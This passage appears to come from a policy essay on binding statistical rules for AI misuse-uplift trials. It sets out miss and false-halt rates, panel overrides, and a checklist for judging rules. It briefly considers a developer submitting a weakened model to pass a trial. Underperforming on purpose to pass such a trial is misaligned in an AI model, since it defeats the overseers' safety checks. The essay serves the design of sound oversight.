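| 3 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The baseline is the true success rate without the model. The calculation assumes that the arms are equal in size, participants succeed or fail independently, and everyone attends and uses only the permitted tools. The figures in the first column are exact, calculated by summing over every possible pair of counts. The other columns use a normal approximation, which came within about two percentage points of the exact figures.

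The rule misses a true doubling 8% or 9% of the time at every trial size. Adding participants mainly makes the rule less likely to halt a harmless model, and using an easier task does the same. With 200 people per arm, the rule halts 2% of useless models if a fifth of people succeed without help, but 34% if the task turns out to be as hard as Active Site's. The baseline success rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong, so the organizers should check it in a pilot.

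Small trials also leave more decisions provisional. If a model triples the success rate from a baseline of 6.6%, a first trial with 75 people per arm leads to a full halt only about a quarter of the time, compared with 84% of the time with 600 per arm.

The writers should then check what happens when each of the other assumptions fails, one at a time. For example, if one in ten people in the comparison arm secretly use the model, the chance of missing a true doubling rises from 9% to 23%, with 200 people per arm and a 20% baseline. Allowing for the second trial raises the total chance of a missed trigger from 9% to about 14%. If the writers find 14% too high, they can set a stricter threshold for clearing a model at the first look.

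### A binding rule or expert judgment

The main argument for a binding rule is that discretion gives interested parties a chance to influence the decision. Even medical editors, who have far less at stake, defended their discretion. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told Goldacre and colleagues that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, although it had endorsed a guideline that requires reporting all of them. A binding rule also gives a rival state a calculation it can check, whereas it could not check whether a panel's members were sincere.

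Supporters of judgment reply that no written rule anticipates everything, and the sample rule's mistake with zero successes supports them. They can also point out that a trial tests only part of the danger, since, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one pathway to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied. Hong and colleagues argue that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models" and has to adapt as evidence arrives. *Principles and Guidelines* similarly prefers graded evidence to yes-or-no significance tests.

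These are good reasons to revise the rule between trials and to publish q alongside the decision, but weaker reasons to let a panel reinterpret a result it has already seen. A government can update its policy every year without changing it just after its own developer fails.

Information from outside the trial is harder for the binding rule to handle. Suppose investigators learn that the developer supplied a weakened version of the model. A purely mechanical rule would still clear the model. The rule therefore needs an override, but an override that stops training carries very different risks from one that lets it continue.

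Suppose the sample rule is used with 200 people per arm and a 20% baseline, and a panel cancels one in five halts regardless of whether they are correct. The chance of missing a model that doubles the success rate rises from 9% to 27%, while the chance of a false halt for a model that multiplies it by 1.5 falls only from 40% to 32%.

A well-informed panel would do better, but it would have to be very accurate. If half of the models have a ratio of 1.5 and half a ratio of 2, and the panel cancels 80% of the false halts, it does more good than harm only if it wrongly cancels fewer than about 3.5% of the correct ones. This limit is so low because, under the rule, a missed trigger counts as ten times as bad as a false halt. People who prefer a loss ratio near 1 could reasonably give a panel more freedom.

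### Limiting an override

An override that stops training can be fairly easy to use. A simple majority of the monitoring committee could impose a provisional halt on a model that passed its trial. The halt would end within 90 days unless a new trial supported it. Without this limit, a state could use the override to hold back a rival state's developer.

An override that lets training continue should be available only on grounds listed in advance in the rule, such as an arithmetic error or mixed-up samples. The belief that a result is implausible shouldn't be one of them. An override should require a large majority of the committee, not counting representatives of the developer's own state, and the committee should publish its reasons before training resumes. Permission to continue training should expire when the repeat trial is due.

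A powerful state can ignore these provisions, as it can any clause in the agreement. But a state faces worse consequences for breaking a published rule than for persuading a friendly panel, as FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisers' vote suggests. A narrow override also gives a state with a real grievance an alternative to leaving the agreement.

### A checklist for judging someone else's rule

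- Could two teams that have never spoken to each other compute the same decision from the same data?
- Does every possible result, including zero successes and missing data, lead to exactly one decision?
- Could a result that is better for the model ever lead to a stricter decision?
- How often does the rule halt a harmless model if fewer people succeed than planned?
- How often does it clear a model whose true uplift equals the margin, and would its writers defend that figure in public?
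- If the trial is late or badly run, who benefits?
- Is there a dated public copy of the rule from before the first session, with every later change marked?
- Who can override the result, in which direction, and for how long?
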